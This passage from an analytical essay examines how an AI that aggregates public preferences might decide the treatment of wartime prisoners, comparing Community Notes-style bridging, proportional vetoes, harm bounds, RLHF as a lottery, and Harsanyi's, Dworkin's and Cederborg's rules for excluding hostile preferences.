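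Giving former enemies a veto also has a drawback, because it protects the guilty among them. In Bangladesh, giving supporters of Jamaat-e-Islami a veto might have saved Abdul Quader Mollah from execution, but it might also have prevented the war crimes trials, which a large majority of the public wanted.

### Who draws the boundaries

Konya and colleagues made Palestinian citizens of Israel a third group because dividing participants only into Israelis and Palestinians risked marginalising people who may not fully identify with either side. The choice was reasonable, but it made agreement harder to reach. Splitting a group can never raise a statement's score, because a group's approval always lies between the highest and lowest approval among its parts. Every further split by age, religion or region creates smaller groups whose low approval can reduce the score.

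The team recognised that if they required agreement across many demographic groups, one low and possibly mistaken estimate could eliminate a good statement. They therefore also selected statements with a second method, which infers the opposing sides from the votes. It comes from Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social media platform X.

Community Notes lets volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. For each rating, a statistical model estimates how generous the rater is, how helpful the note is, and where both stand on a line that separates people who usually disagree. If raters at one end of the line like a note and those at the other end don't, the model attributes the difference to the note's slant. X publishes a note if its estimated helpfulness is high enough and its slant is small enough.

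In a simplified version, suppose 80 raters stand at +1 on the line and 20 at −1, and an average note gets a rating of 0.5. If the 80 rate a note 1 and the 20 rate it 0, the model can fit every rating as 0.5 plus half the rater's position, so it assigns the note no extra helpfulness even though 80 percent of raters approved of it. A note that all 100 rate 1 gets 0.5 extra helpfulness. The real model adds penalties and filters, but this is the basic reason a large one-sided majority cannot publish a note just by outnumbering the other side.

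In the example electorate, letting an algorithm find the groups would help the punishers, even though it may seem fairer than letting the winning side draw them. The former enemies approve of leniency and supervision, as do the 80 victors who are not punishers. An algorithm that grouped voters only by their approvals would put all 110 of them in one group and the 20 punishers in the other. The punishers could then block leniency, and the former enemies would no longer have a group of their own.

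A single line can also miss the division that matters. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, fitted a version of the model to 213 million ratings and found that people disagree along at least two lines. The first is roughly left against right, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5 percent of those that divided people least on the second line and 11.7 percent of those that divided them most. Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should publish more of this last group, since some of those notes may simply be less helpful.

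Meta has adopted a similar system. In 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, advised against introducing it in countries in crisis or protracted conflict. The board warns in *Community Notes* that if the algorithm looks for agreement across the wrong division, it may publish harmful notes that the majority groups agree on and a minority does not. After a war, an AI could make the same mistake by reporting that a policy has broad support because both of the winning side's political parties accept it, without checking whether any former enemy agrees.

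### What bridging has done on X

Most studies of Community Notes measure what happens to a post once a note appears. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked about 40,000 posts in 2023. They compared each post that received a published note with a weighted mix of posts that had spread in the same way but received none. Notes cut reposts by 46.1 percent after they appeared, but by only 11.6 percent over a post's whole life, because much of the sharing had happened before the note appeared.

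A larger study, which the University of Giessen's *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media* summarises, found that notes reduced the later spread of posts by 61.2 percent. It also found that users were much more likely to delete a post if it had a note. But *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no measurable improvement in what users posted afterwards.

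This evidence supports publishing notes, but it does not show that a bridging rule chooses them better than a majority would. The best evidence on that question comes from X, which used a form of majority rule until 28 February 2022. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares the months before and after the switch. The division of contributors into two camps became less clear, even among those active in both periods, but the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32 to 39 percent. Independent evaluators rated the later notes higher on average, but the difference could have been due to chance.

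Bertani and colleagues point out that other changes at X may have affected these results. If the rule did cause the change, people may adapt to a bridging rule by looking beyond their own side, which no calculation with fixed preferences can capture. It is unclear whether punishers would do the same, since a punisher who can already block release has much less reason to appeal to the other camp than a contributor who wants her note published.

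Bridging also left more notes undecided than majority rule had. Laprevotte (2026) reports in *Needs More Ratings* that X publishes about 9 percent of notes, on average 26 hours after the original post. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had published 27.2 percent of notes about scams but only 6.3 percent of those about Israel and Gaza. The rule therefore reaches a decision less often on the kind of subject for which a post-war government would want it. Failing to decide a prisoner's case could also do more harm than leaving a misleading post without a note, because the prisoner may lose years.

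### Withheld and faked agreement

People can game a bridging rule by withholding approval they would honestly give. Suppose the groups are victors and former enemies, and seven of the 30 former enemies approve only of leniency. Approval for supervision among the former enemies then falls to 77 percent, below leniency's 80 percent, so leniency wins. The punishers cannot gain this way with these groups, because if they approve only of punishment, supervision falls to 80 percent and ties with leniency, which they like less.

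The punishers do much better as a separate group. By approving only of punishment, they reduce all three treatments to 0, and nothing can change without their consent. Their leaders could then demand concessions in return for accepting supervision, as an armed faction might in peace talks.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, found a similar weakness by running X's published algorithm on simulated raters and notes. If 5 to 20 percent of raters coordinated, they could keep helpful notes of their choice from appearing. Even without coordination, the system broke down when about 12 percent of raters consistently marked down notes they knew to be helpful. The algorithm tries to remove unreliable raters by comparing them with the consensus, but by that point they had shifted it. The simulations leave out some of the defences in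 X's full system. Still, punitive minorities made up 10 to 20 percent or more in the polls, enough to block helpful notes in the simulations.

Support from both sides can also be faked. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) shows that small groups of coordinated raters could make some poor notes on X appear to have support from people who usually disagree. The researchers have since added protections to X's algorithm.

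If people state their own membership, as they usually do in online dialogues, they can game fixed groups more simply by lying about which side they belong to. If ten of the 20 punishers claim to be former enemies, punishment appears to have 11 percent support among the victors and 25 percent among the former enemies. It still loses badly, but its score rises from 0 to 11 percent, and an official defending a harsh policy could say that some people on both sides supported it. Checking membership against a list of prisoners would expose the impostors.

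A few very active people can have a large effect even if nobody cheats. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, reran X's algorithm without the ten most active of its roughly 1.3 million raters. Of 152,565 published notes, 4,587 lost their published status. The most active raters were also more politically one-sided than the rest. Requiring support from both sides therefore does not cancel the advantage of people who take part more often.

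### Vetoes in proportion to size

Laprevotte notes that nobody has formally described what bridging algorithms of this kind guarantee. The proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin first studied in 1981, limits vetoes more precisely. Under it, any group of people who agree can rule out some of the options, but the share they rule out must be smaller than the group's share of the electorate. Nobody has to define the groups in advance. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) applies this idea to statements people might agree on.

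With three treatments, a group needs more than a third of the votes to rule one out. The 20 punishers among 100 citizens therefore cannot rule out leniency. The other 80 can rule out up to two treatments, and they all prefer supervision to punishment, so they can rule out punishment. Leniency and supervision both remain, and the citizens need another rule to choose between them.

The punishers would have more power if the list were longer. Given a thousand detailed policies, they could rule out nearly a fifth, presumably starting with the most lenient.

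The imprisoned former enemies also lose their separate veto under this method. They are 30 of 130 voters, or 23 percent, which is too few to rule out one of three treatments. They do not need a veto in the example, because 80 of the 100 victors also oppose punishment. But if all 100 victors wanted punishment, they could rule out both leniency and supervision, and the prisoners could not stop them. A bridging rule that treated the prisoners as a group would still block punishment, regardless of how many prisoners there were.

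## Limits on harm and on hostile preferences

A veto protects former enemies by letting them block an option. A designer can also build protection into the AI's goals, either by setting a harm bound, which limits how badly anyone may fare, or by telling the AI to ignore wishes to hurt other people.

### Measuring what an AI does to each person

In August 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues published a method for setting such limits. It starts by summarising an AI's decisions in a short list of numbers called the impact vector.

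Suppose the government gives the AI one file per prisoner. Half of the files let it choose between release with full rights and supervision, and the other half between imprisonment and supervision. An AI that flipped a coin for each file would release a quarter of the prisoners with full rights and imprison another quarter. The impact vector is the AI's actual rates of release and imprisonment minus these baseline rates. An AI that always chose supervision would have rates of zero for both, so its impact vector would be (−0.25, −0.25).

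A person's preferences become a list of the same length, which gives the value she places on each outcome compared with supervision.

| Group | Weight on full release | Weight on imprisonment |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens who favour leniency | 1 | −1 |
| Citizens who favour supervision | −1 | −2 |
| Punishers | −1 | k − 1 |
| Former enemies | 1 | −9 |

To calculate how well someone does, the designer multiplies each weight by the matching number in the impact vector and adds the results. If the AI always chooses supervision, a former enemy gets 1 × (−0.25) + (−9) × (−0.25) = 2. He is 2 points better off, on average, than if the AI had flipped coins.

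Welfare is therefore linear in the impact vector, so if the AI departs twice as far from coin-flipping in the same direction, everyone's gains and losses double. The designer can add up a whole population's weights and multiply the total by the impact vector once. The 100 citizens' combined weight on imprisonment is 20k − 140, which is positive when k exceeds 7, the same threshold as under the utilitarian sum.

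Welfare is not linear in the model's internal settings. Doubling the settings might raise the chance of a particular choice from 73 to 88 percent, but nothing can raise it above 100. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the achievable impact vectors form a simple shape with flat sides, a square in this example, and that every point inside it corresponds to a model the designer could build, so she can choose the consequences she wants and work back to the model.

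The method assumes that people's preferences are weighted sums of the features the designer has recorded. The researchers checked this by testing models that allowed more complicated preferences. These models predicted people's choices better in only one of four datasets, and ignoring the added complexity lost at most 4 percent of total welfare. But if the features leave out something people care about, the guarantees hold only for the features that were recorded. For example, a system that recorded the length of prison sentences but not prison conditions could guarantee a limit on harm and still miss most of the harm.

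### Counting only the direction of a preference

A person who can report her own weights has a reason to inflate them. Wojtowicz and colleagues remove that reason by having the AI record only which treatment a person prefers for each kind of file, not how strongly. The AI then chooses by majority vote, or by any other rule under which extra support never hurts a treatment.

A punisher with a k of 2 and one with a k of 2,000 then cast the same vote. Neither can gain by voting against her preference, because doing so can only raise the chance of the treatment she likes less in those files and has no effect in the others. In the example, as under majority rule, supervision wins if only the citizens vote, and leniency wins if the former enemies vote too.

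Classic results in voting theory severely limit strategyproof rules when there are three or more options. That limit does not apply to voting file by file, because each file has only two options and people's wishes about one file do not depend on what happens in another.

The protection disappears if the AI considers all three treatments for the same prisoner in successive votes. Suppose it compares supervision with punishment, then the winner with leniency. If everyone votes honestly, supervision wins both votes. But the 40 citizens who favour leniency can pretend to prefer punishment in the first vote. Punishment then beats supervision by 60 to 40, and leniency beats punishment by 80 to 20. If enough of the other citizens also voted tactically, the prisoner could be imprisoned by accident.

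### Drawing a person at random

Another strategyproof rule is random dictatorship, which draws one person at random and does what that person wants. In the example, with all three treatments available, including the former enemies in the draw lowers the chance of punishment from 20 percent to 15 percent.

The AI could draw once for all 30 prisoners or separately for each. If only citizens were in the draw, an average of six prisoners would go to prison either way, and Wojtowicz and colleagues treat the two methods as equivalent. But the chance that at least one of them goes to prison would be 20 percent with a single draw and 99.9 percent with separate draws.

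Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can match the average results of an actual lottery, exactly or as closely as the designer likes, by varying its answers. They also prove that, under their assumptions, ordinary RLHF has the same average effect as picking a random labeller for each question and copying that person's choice. A developer may therefore be training something close to a lottery over how prisoners are treated, even if she would never choose to use one, unless she pushes the model hard towards high-scoring answers.

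When a few people strongly want one outcome and nearly everyone else mildly prefers the opposite, random dictatorship can lose almost all of the welfare that the best policy would achieve. Suppose all 100 citizens preferred punishment to supervision by 1 point each, while the 30 former enemies dreaded it as much as before. Punishment would do 170 points more harm than good, but a draw among all 130 people would select it 77 percent of the time.

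Wojtowicz and colleagues measured the loss on real choices in four areas. People chose which of two patients should get a kidney, which recipient should get donated food, which of two language-model answers was better, and which of two groups to save in a trolley problem.

| Type of decision | Welfare lost under random dictatorship | Average gap between majority and minority |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 66 percentage points |
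| Language-model answers | 26.0% | 60 percentage points |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 52 percentage points |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 41 percentage points |

A random draw lost more when people were more evenly divided. In the version of the example with two treatments per file, a random draw would lose 47 percent among the citizens if k were 2, which is worse than any of the four.

The datasets provide little evidence about punishment after a war. The food data came from only 19 people, though the language-model data came from 2,387. People disagreed about kidneys and food mostly in how much each consideration mattered, and seldom about whether it counted for or against someone, which is what punishers and prisoners disagree about. The people who answered trolley problems also didn't risk being harmed by the decision.

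### A floor under everyone's welfare

In the test on language-model answers, random dictatorship, RLHF and the utilitarian sum each left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random. A harm bound prevents this by setting a floor for each person's welfare. The AI then maximises total welfare only among the options that keep everyone at or above their floor.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that imposing the bound is equivalent to giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below their floor, just enough to bring them up to it. If the designer sets the same floor for everyone and raises it as high as possible, the rule protects whoever is worst off, as MaxMin-RLHF tries to do.

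With a harm bound, nobody in the test fell below the floor, but average welfare dropped, and it dropped further as the floor rose. A small number of people accounted for the drop. When the researchers removed one of them from the data, everyone else gained. The loss may be justified to protect someone from serious harm, but the bound also lets one person with unusual preferences change the policy for thousands.

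Suppose the government in the example requires every person to have a utility of at least 1, and the AI must choose one treatment for all the prisoners. Only supervision meets this requirement, because punishment leaves 80 citizens and all the former enemies at 0, and leniency leaves the punishers at 0.

The punishers can do better by lying. If they report that supervision is also worth 0 to them, no treatment passes, and the prisoners stay where they are until somebody lowers the floor. If the floor is lowered to 0, all three treatments pass. The AI then picks the one with the largest total, so the punishers' k can affect the choice again.

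Punishers gain even more from the lie if the AI can mix treatments. Wojtowicz and colleagues apply their floors to each person's average welfare, so an AI can satisfy the punishers by punishing only some of the prisoners. If a punisher reports 0 for leniency, 0 for supervision and k for punishment, she reaches her floor of 1 once 1/k of the prisoners are punished. That is three of the 30 when k is 10 and ten when k is 3, so she gets more prisoners punished by claiming to enjoy punishment less.

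The researchers suggest, as one possible floor, that nobody should do worse than under a random choice of treatment. But that random choice includes punishment. If each treatment is equally likely, a punisher expects (k + 1)/3 points. When k is above 2, supervision gives her less than that, so it fails the test even if everyone reports their preferences honestly. With a k of 20, a floor meant to prevent harm would require the AI to imprison at least 32 percent of the prisoners.

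Wojtowicz and colleagues also propose a limit on how much harm one participant can cause the others. The AI leaves one person out, adds up everyone else's welfare, and checks that the total is not too far below what it would be under a reference policy. This limit works well against a utility monster. In the earlier case, 19 punishers have a k of 2 and the twentieth alone decides the utilitarian sum. Without her, the other 99 citizens have a total welfare of 38 under punishment and 139 under supervision. If supervision is the reference policy and the limit allows no loss, the AI cannot choose punishment.

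The limit works badly against a group. If all 20 punishers have a k of 8, then with any one of them left out, the others still have 152 points under punishment and 139 under supervision, so the limit allows punishment. It could also work against a lone prisoner whose dread outweighed a mild wish shared by everyone else.

Under another of their rules, people are expected to accept a loss if the public gains enough. In the example with former enemies included, replacing supervision with leniency takes 1 point from each punisher and gives the population an average of 0.08 points. A punisher would accept the change only if she gave about 93 percent of the weight in her judgement to the public's average welfare and 7 percent to her own wishes. Few people give the public that much weight on any issue, and punishers are unlikely to do so here.

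All of these bounds count a loss the same way whatever caused it. A prisoner in a cell is below his floor, and so is a punisher who has to watch a prisoner go free. Raising or lowering the floor cannot distinguish a person who is being harmed from a person whose wish to see others harmed is being denied. To make that distinction, the rule has to consider what each preference is about.

### Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences

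In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that if society's choices under uncertainty are consistent, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone in it is, then society must be maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite this theorem as a reason for adding up utilities, but Harsanyi thought some preferences should be left out of the sum.

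In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), John Harsanyi argued for excluding clearly antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He thought people's moral obligations to one another rest on general goodwill, which may oblige them to help someone get what he wants but cannot oblige them to help him hurt someone else out of spite. A malicious person remains a member of the moral community, and his other preferences still count.

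This answers the utility monster problem. A wish for prisoners to suffer has zero weight, so multiplying it by k has no effect, however large k is.

If the AI excludes all the punishers' wishes about the prisoners and counts the former enemies, leniency scores 420, supervision 390 and punishment zero. If it doesn't count the former enemies, leniency and supervision tie at 120.

Removing all those wishes may go too far, since the punishers also prefer supervision to leniency by 1 point each. Some of them may want former fighters to report to the police every week because they fear another war, and others because they like to see the fighters humiliated. If the AI removes only the wish for punishment and keeps the preference for supervision, supervision wins among the citizens by 140 to 120. With the former enemies included, leniency still wins, by 420 to 410. So when the former enemies have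 no vote, the outcome depends on why 20 people want supervision, even though supervision looks moderate on its face.

### Dworkin's personal and external preferences

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished preferences by whose life they are about. He developed the idea in a 1976 article on university admissions in The New York Review of Books. In 1945 a Black man named Sweatt had applied to the University of Texas Law School, which rejected him because state law allowed only white students.

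Dworkin imagined how a committee without any prejudice of its own might have defended excluding Sweatt. It could have argued that law firms could not hire Black lawyers without ruining their practice, and that former students would give less money if the school admitted a Black student. The committee might have regretted both facts and still concluded that the exclusion was best for the community as a whole. That calculation could have been correct, and Dworkin wanted to explain why excluding Sweatt would still have been wrong.

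Dworkin's explanation relies on a distinction from his book *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), as summarised by BLTC Research, which runs a website on utilitarianism. Personal preferences are about what I do or get, and external preferences are about what other people do or get. Dworkin argued that equal respect requires counting only personal preferences, because external ones lead to double counting. My wish to be rich and my neighbour's wish to be rich should each count once, but if my wish that he be poor also counts, he no longer has an equal share in the calculation.

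In the example, the 30 former enemies prefer supervision to punishment by 9 points each, or 270 in total. If k is 10, the punishers prefer punishment by 180 in total. Counting these hostile preferences offsets two-thirds of the former enemies' preference for supervision, so each former enemy in effect gets a third of one person's weight.

Dworkin's rule excludes kind preferences as well as cruel ones. A citizen who wants the prisoners released for their own sake has an external preference, so the rule excludes it along with the punishers' preferences. If none of the 100 citizens had a personal stake, the prisoners' own preferences would decide the outcome, and leniency would win by 300 to 270.

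Some citizens, however, have a personal stake because they might be attacked. Suppose the 40 who favour supervision want it for their own safety and everyone else's preferences are external. Supervision then wins by 350 to 340. To apply either Dworkin's rule or Harsanyi's, an AI has to know the reasons for people's preferences, which a ballot does not record.

Personal preferences can also depend on other people's hostility. A law firm that refused to hire Sweatt might have cared only about its income, but that depended on its clients' prejudice. After a war, a family that has moved into a prisoner's farmhouse has a personal reason to want him locked up for as long as possible, even if it bears him no ill will. Neither Harsanyi's exclusion of malice nor Dworkin's distinction, applied mechanically, would keep this preference from being counted.

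### Whether a demand for justice is an external preference

After the article appeared, a lawyer named Michael Winger objected that arguments for welfare programmes, and for any form of charity, also depend on external preferences. Dworkin replied in The New York Review of Books that July that he had claimed only that the popularity of such a preference could not alone justify a policy. He had never said that external preferences were bad in themselves, and he thought nobody could be a liberal without holding some.

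He wrote that a welfare programme might be justified because it gives people more of what they want for themselves. It might also be justified by an argument about fairness, but programmes of social justice "must stand or fall on their own merits", so that argument would be equally good or bad whatever the majority thought of it.

The same reply covers the demand for fair trials. Many of the Uruguayans who campaigned against the amnesty for military officers were expressing external preferences, because they wanted something to happen to other people. An AI that followed Dworkin would not count those wishes. But the case for trying officers who tortured prisoners never depended on how many Uruguayans wanted it, so the two referendum defeats did not weaken it.

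This is a good answer for a court or a parliament, which can judge an argument. It is less useful to a government that has told its AI to do what the public would want, because an AI that only combines preferences has no way to assess an argument about fairness. Somebody would have to decide outside the system that people accused of serious crimes will stand trial, and then let the AI work within that decision.

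Some of what victims want is also plainly personal, because it concerns their own lives. A Colombian family may want to learn where the FARC left a relative's body so they can bury it. Dworkin's rule could count that wish in full while ignoring the same family's wish to see the killers in prison.

### A say over preferences about oneself

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Thomas Cederborg considers an ordinary person whom an AI might hurt. He argues that what matters most to this person is which preferences about them the AI adopts, because a clever AI that wants to hurt someone will find ways around most obstacles. The person therefore needs some influence over the adoption of those preferences, and none of the usual ways of combining a population's wishes provides it.

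Cederborg illustrates this with a man named Dave, who cracks his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else wants the AI to change him so that he no longer likes it. They all feel equally strongly, nobody has views about autonomy, and the change would have no side effects. An AI that does what the group wants would change Dave, which it could not do if it gave him a meaningful say over preferences about himself. Cederborg concludes that no AI can both do whatever the group wants and give individuals such a say, so protecting individuals means giving up the first aim.

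Cederborg has suggested a rule under which a preference about a person would count only if it expressed concern for that person's wellbeing, or if that person would approve of the AI taking it into account. The rule keeps the kind wishes that Dworkin would exclude, and the AI would not have to identify malice, which Harsanyi's approach requires. A wish to punish a prisoner would not count, whether it came from sadism, religious duty or a sincere theory of justice, unless it expressed concern for him or he would approve of the AI taking it into account.

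In the example, the rule removes the punishers' wishes however large k is. Read strictly, it also removes the wishes of the 40 citizens who favour supervision, unless they want it for the prisoners' sake. That leaves the former enemies and the citizens who favour leniency, and leniency wins by 380 to 310. The prisoners might approve of supervision anyway, since they lose only 1 point under it and it may persuade the government to release them. But prisoners will agree to a lot to get out of a camp, so an AI should not treat their signatures as proof that they approve.

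Cederborg calls this kind of influence necessary for safety but not sufficient. His argument is most convincing for an AI so powerful that nobody could resist or correct it. If an AI instead recommends to officials how to treat prisoners, and courts hear appeals, a prisoner has other protections and less need of a veto over other people's wishes. After a civil war, though, the prisoner might not want to rely on the courts.

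### Why requiring everyone to gain leaves nothing to choose

A designer could avoid sorting preferences by allowing the AI to do only what makes nobody worse off. Economists call a change that benefits someone and harms no one a Pareto improvement. Hurting the prisoners would never qualify, because it would make them worse off.

This requirement arose as a fix for the bargaining proposal that Cederborg criticised, in which a randomly chosen person decides the outcome if the talks fail, and those who want to do the most harm gain the most. In the example, suppose all 130 people take part. If the punishers want long imprisonment, a former enemy can expect about 8.2 points from the random draw, so he would never agree to prison, which he values at 0. If they instead want to torture him, which he values at −100, his expected score falls to −7.2, and he would do better to agree to prison.

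Allowing only Pareto improvements removes the threat of torture, but Cederborg argues that it also rules out everything else a powerful AI could do, because in a large population someone will think any action makes things worse. Suppose the prisoners are in a temporary camp. The punishers regard both release and supervision as worse than the camp, and the prisoners regard punishment as worse, so the AI may not choose any of the three. One punisher and one prisoner are enough to produce this result.

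Cederborg extends the argument to an AI that does nothing. Some people believe that anyone with the power to punish the wicked has a duty to do so. For them, a world in which a powerful AI lets the wicked go unpunished could be worse than one with no such AI.

An AI that made the country much richer could offer the punishers land or money, and they might accept the prisoners' release in return. Cederborg argues that among billions of people, some will refuse any offer. That is very plausible, but in a country with a few hundred citizens, everyone might accept some offer. The payments would then go to people who wanted others to suffer, and those who objected most to the release could ask for the most.

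Ignoring hostile losses would also help in the example. If the punishers' displeasure did not count, leniency and supervision would both be better than the camp for everyone whose preferences still counted. But people can block agreement without being hostile. Cederborg imagines two followers of ancient Egyptian religion who each feel bound to rebuild a different temple from the same stones. Neither wishes anyone ill, and either demand would be easy to meet alone. If each would rather lose the stones in an accident than see the other's temple built, the AI can satisfy only one of them.

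### Deciding which wishes to ignore

Harsanyi, Dworkin and Cederborg would all ignore a plain wish for prisoners to suffer, but they disagree about much of what people would ask for after a war. The table applies their rules to some likely wishes.

| What a citizen wants | Harsanyi | Dworkin | Cederborg |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prisoners to suffer | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
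| The prisoners released for their own sake | Counts | Does not count | Counts |
| To be safe from attack | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Long sentences to protect other people from a new war | Counts | Does not count | Counts only if the prisoners approve |
| A fair trial for an officer accused of murder | Counts unless the motive is malice or resentment | Needs an argument that does not rest on popularity | Counts only if it shows concern for him or he approves |
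| To keep a prisoner's farm | Counts | Counts | Unclear |

In the scenario, the winning side would apply these categories. Harsanyi's list is the easiest to abuse because it depends on motive. An official could describe a prisoner's demand for his house back as envy and his complaints about the camp as resentment, yet might regard the punishers as people with a strong sense of justice. Even NORC's staff, who had no stake in the answer, made some debatable choices when they sorted Americans' wishes for Japan.

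Dworkin's and Cederborg's rules leave less room for this, since it is usually easier to tell whom a wish is about than why someone has it. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own floors and weights, which "concentrate power in whoever sets them". They add that developers using RLHF already make such choices implicitly when they decide who gets to label. If a government publishes its list of excluded wishes, people can at least object to what is on it.

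Excluding hostile preferences has no effect on those the AI fails to identify. Suppose the AI counts the former enemies and uses the utilitarian sum, and each punisher has a k of 100. Punishment loses if the AI identifies 16 of the 20 punishers, since the remaining four contribute 400 points against leniency's 420. If it identifies only 15, punishment wins with 500. A single punisher with a k above 420 could decide the outcome if the AI missed her. A designer who excludes hostile preferences would therefore be wise to also limit the influence of strong ones, for example by counting only which option each person prefers and not how strongly.

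Fair trials are harder to justify under Cederborg's rule than under Dworkin's. A general who ordered a massacre will seldom approve of other people's wish to try him, and hardly anyone wants the trial for his benefit, so the rule would ignore the survivors' demand along with the mob's. As under Dworkin's rule, a government could provide for trials separately, through laws that also apply to its own soldiers. But Cederborg designed his rule for an AI that decides everything, so there would be no separate court to try the general.

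A consent rule could also block disarmament. Suppose ten of the 30 former enemies have hidden rifles and intend to keep them. The citizens want these men to hand the rifles over, but that preference is about the men, does not come from concern for them, and does not have their approval, so the rule could require the AI to ignore it. The citizens would then have to live beside armed men who recently tried to kill them.

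The best reply is to count what the citizens want for themselves. Each wants not to be shot, which is a preference about her own life, and an AI may collect the rifles to prevent that. Dworkin would count this preference as personal. Cederborg's rule also seems to allow it, since he specifies in his example that changing Dave serves no further purpose.

But punishers can use the same reply. A woman who wants the prisoners to suffer can say she will never feel safe until they are behind bars. The AI could test this by proposing that they be supervised instead, with weapons searches and a ban on coming near her town, in a way that would keep her just as safe. Someone who wants safety should find that about as good as prison. If she still prefers prison, she must have a reason other than her safety.
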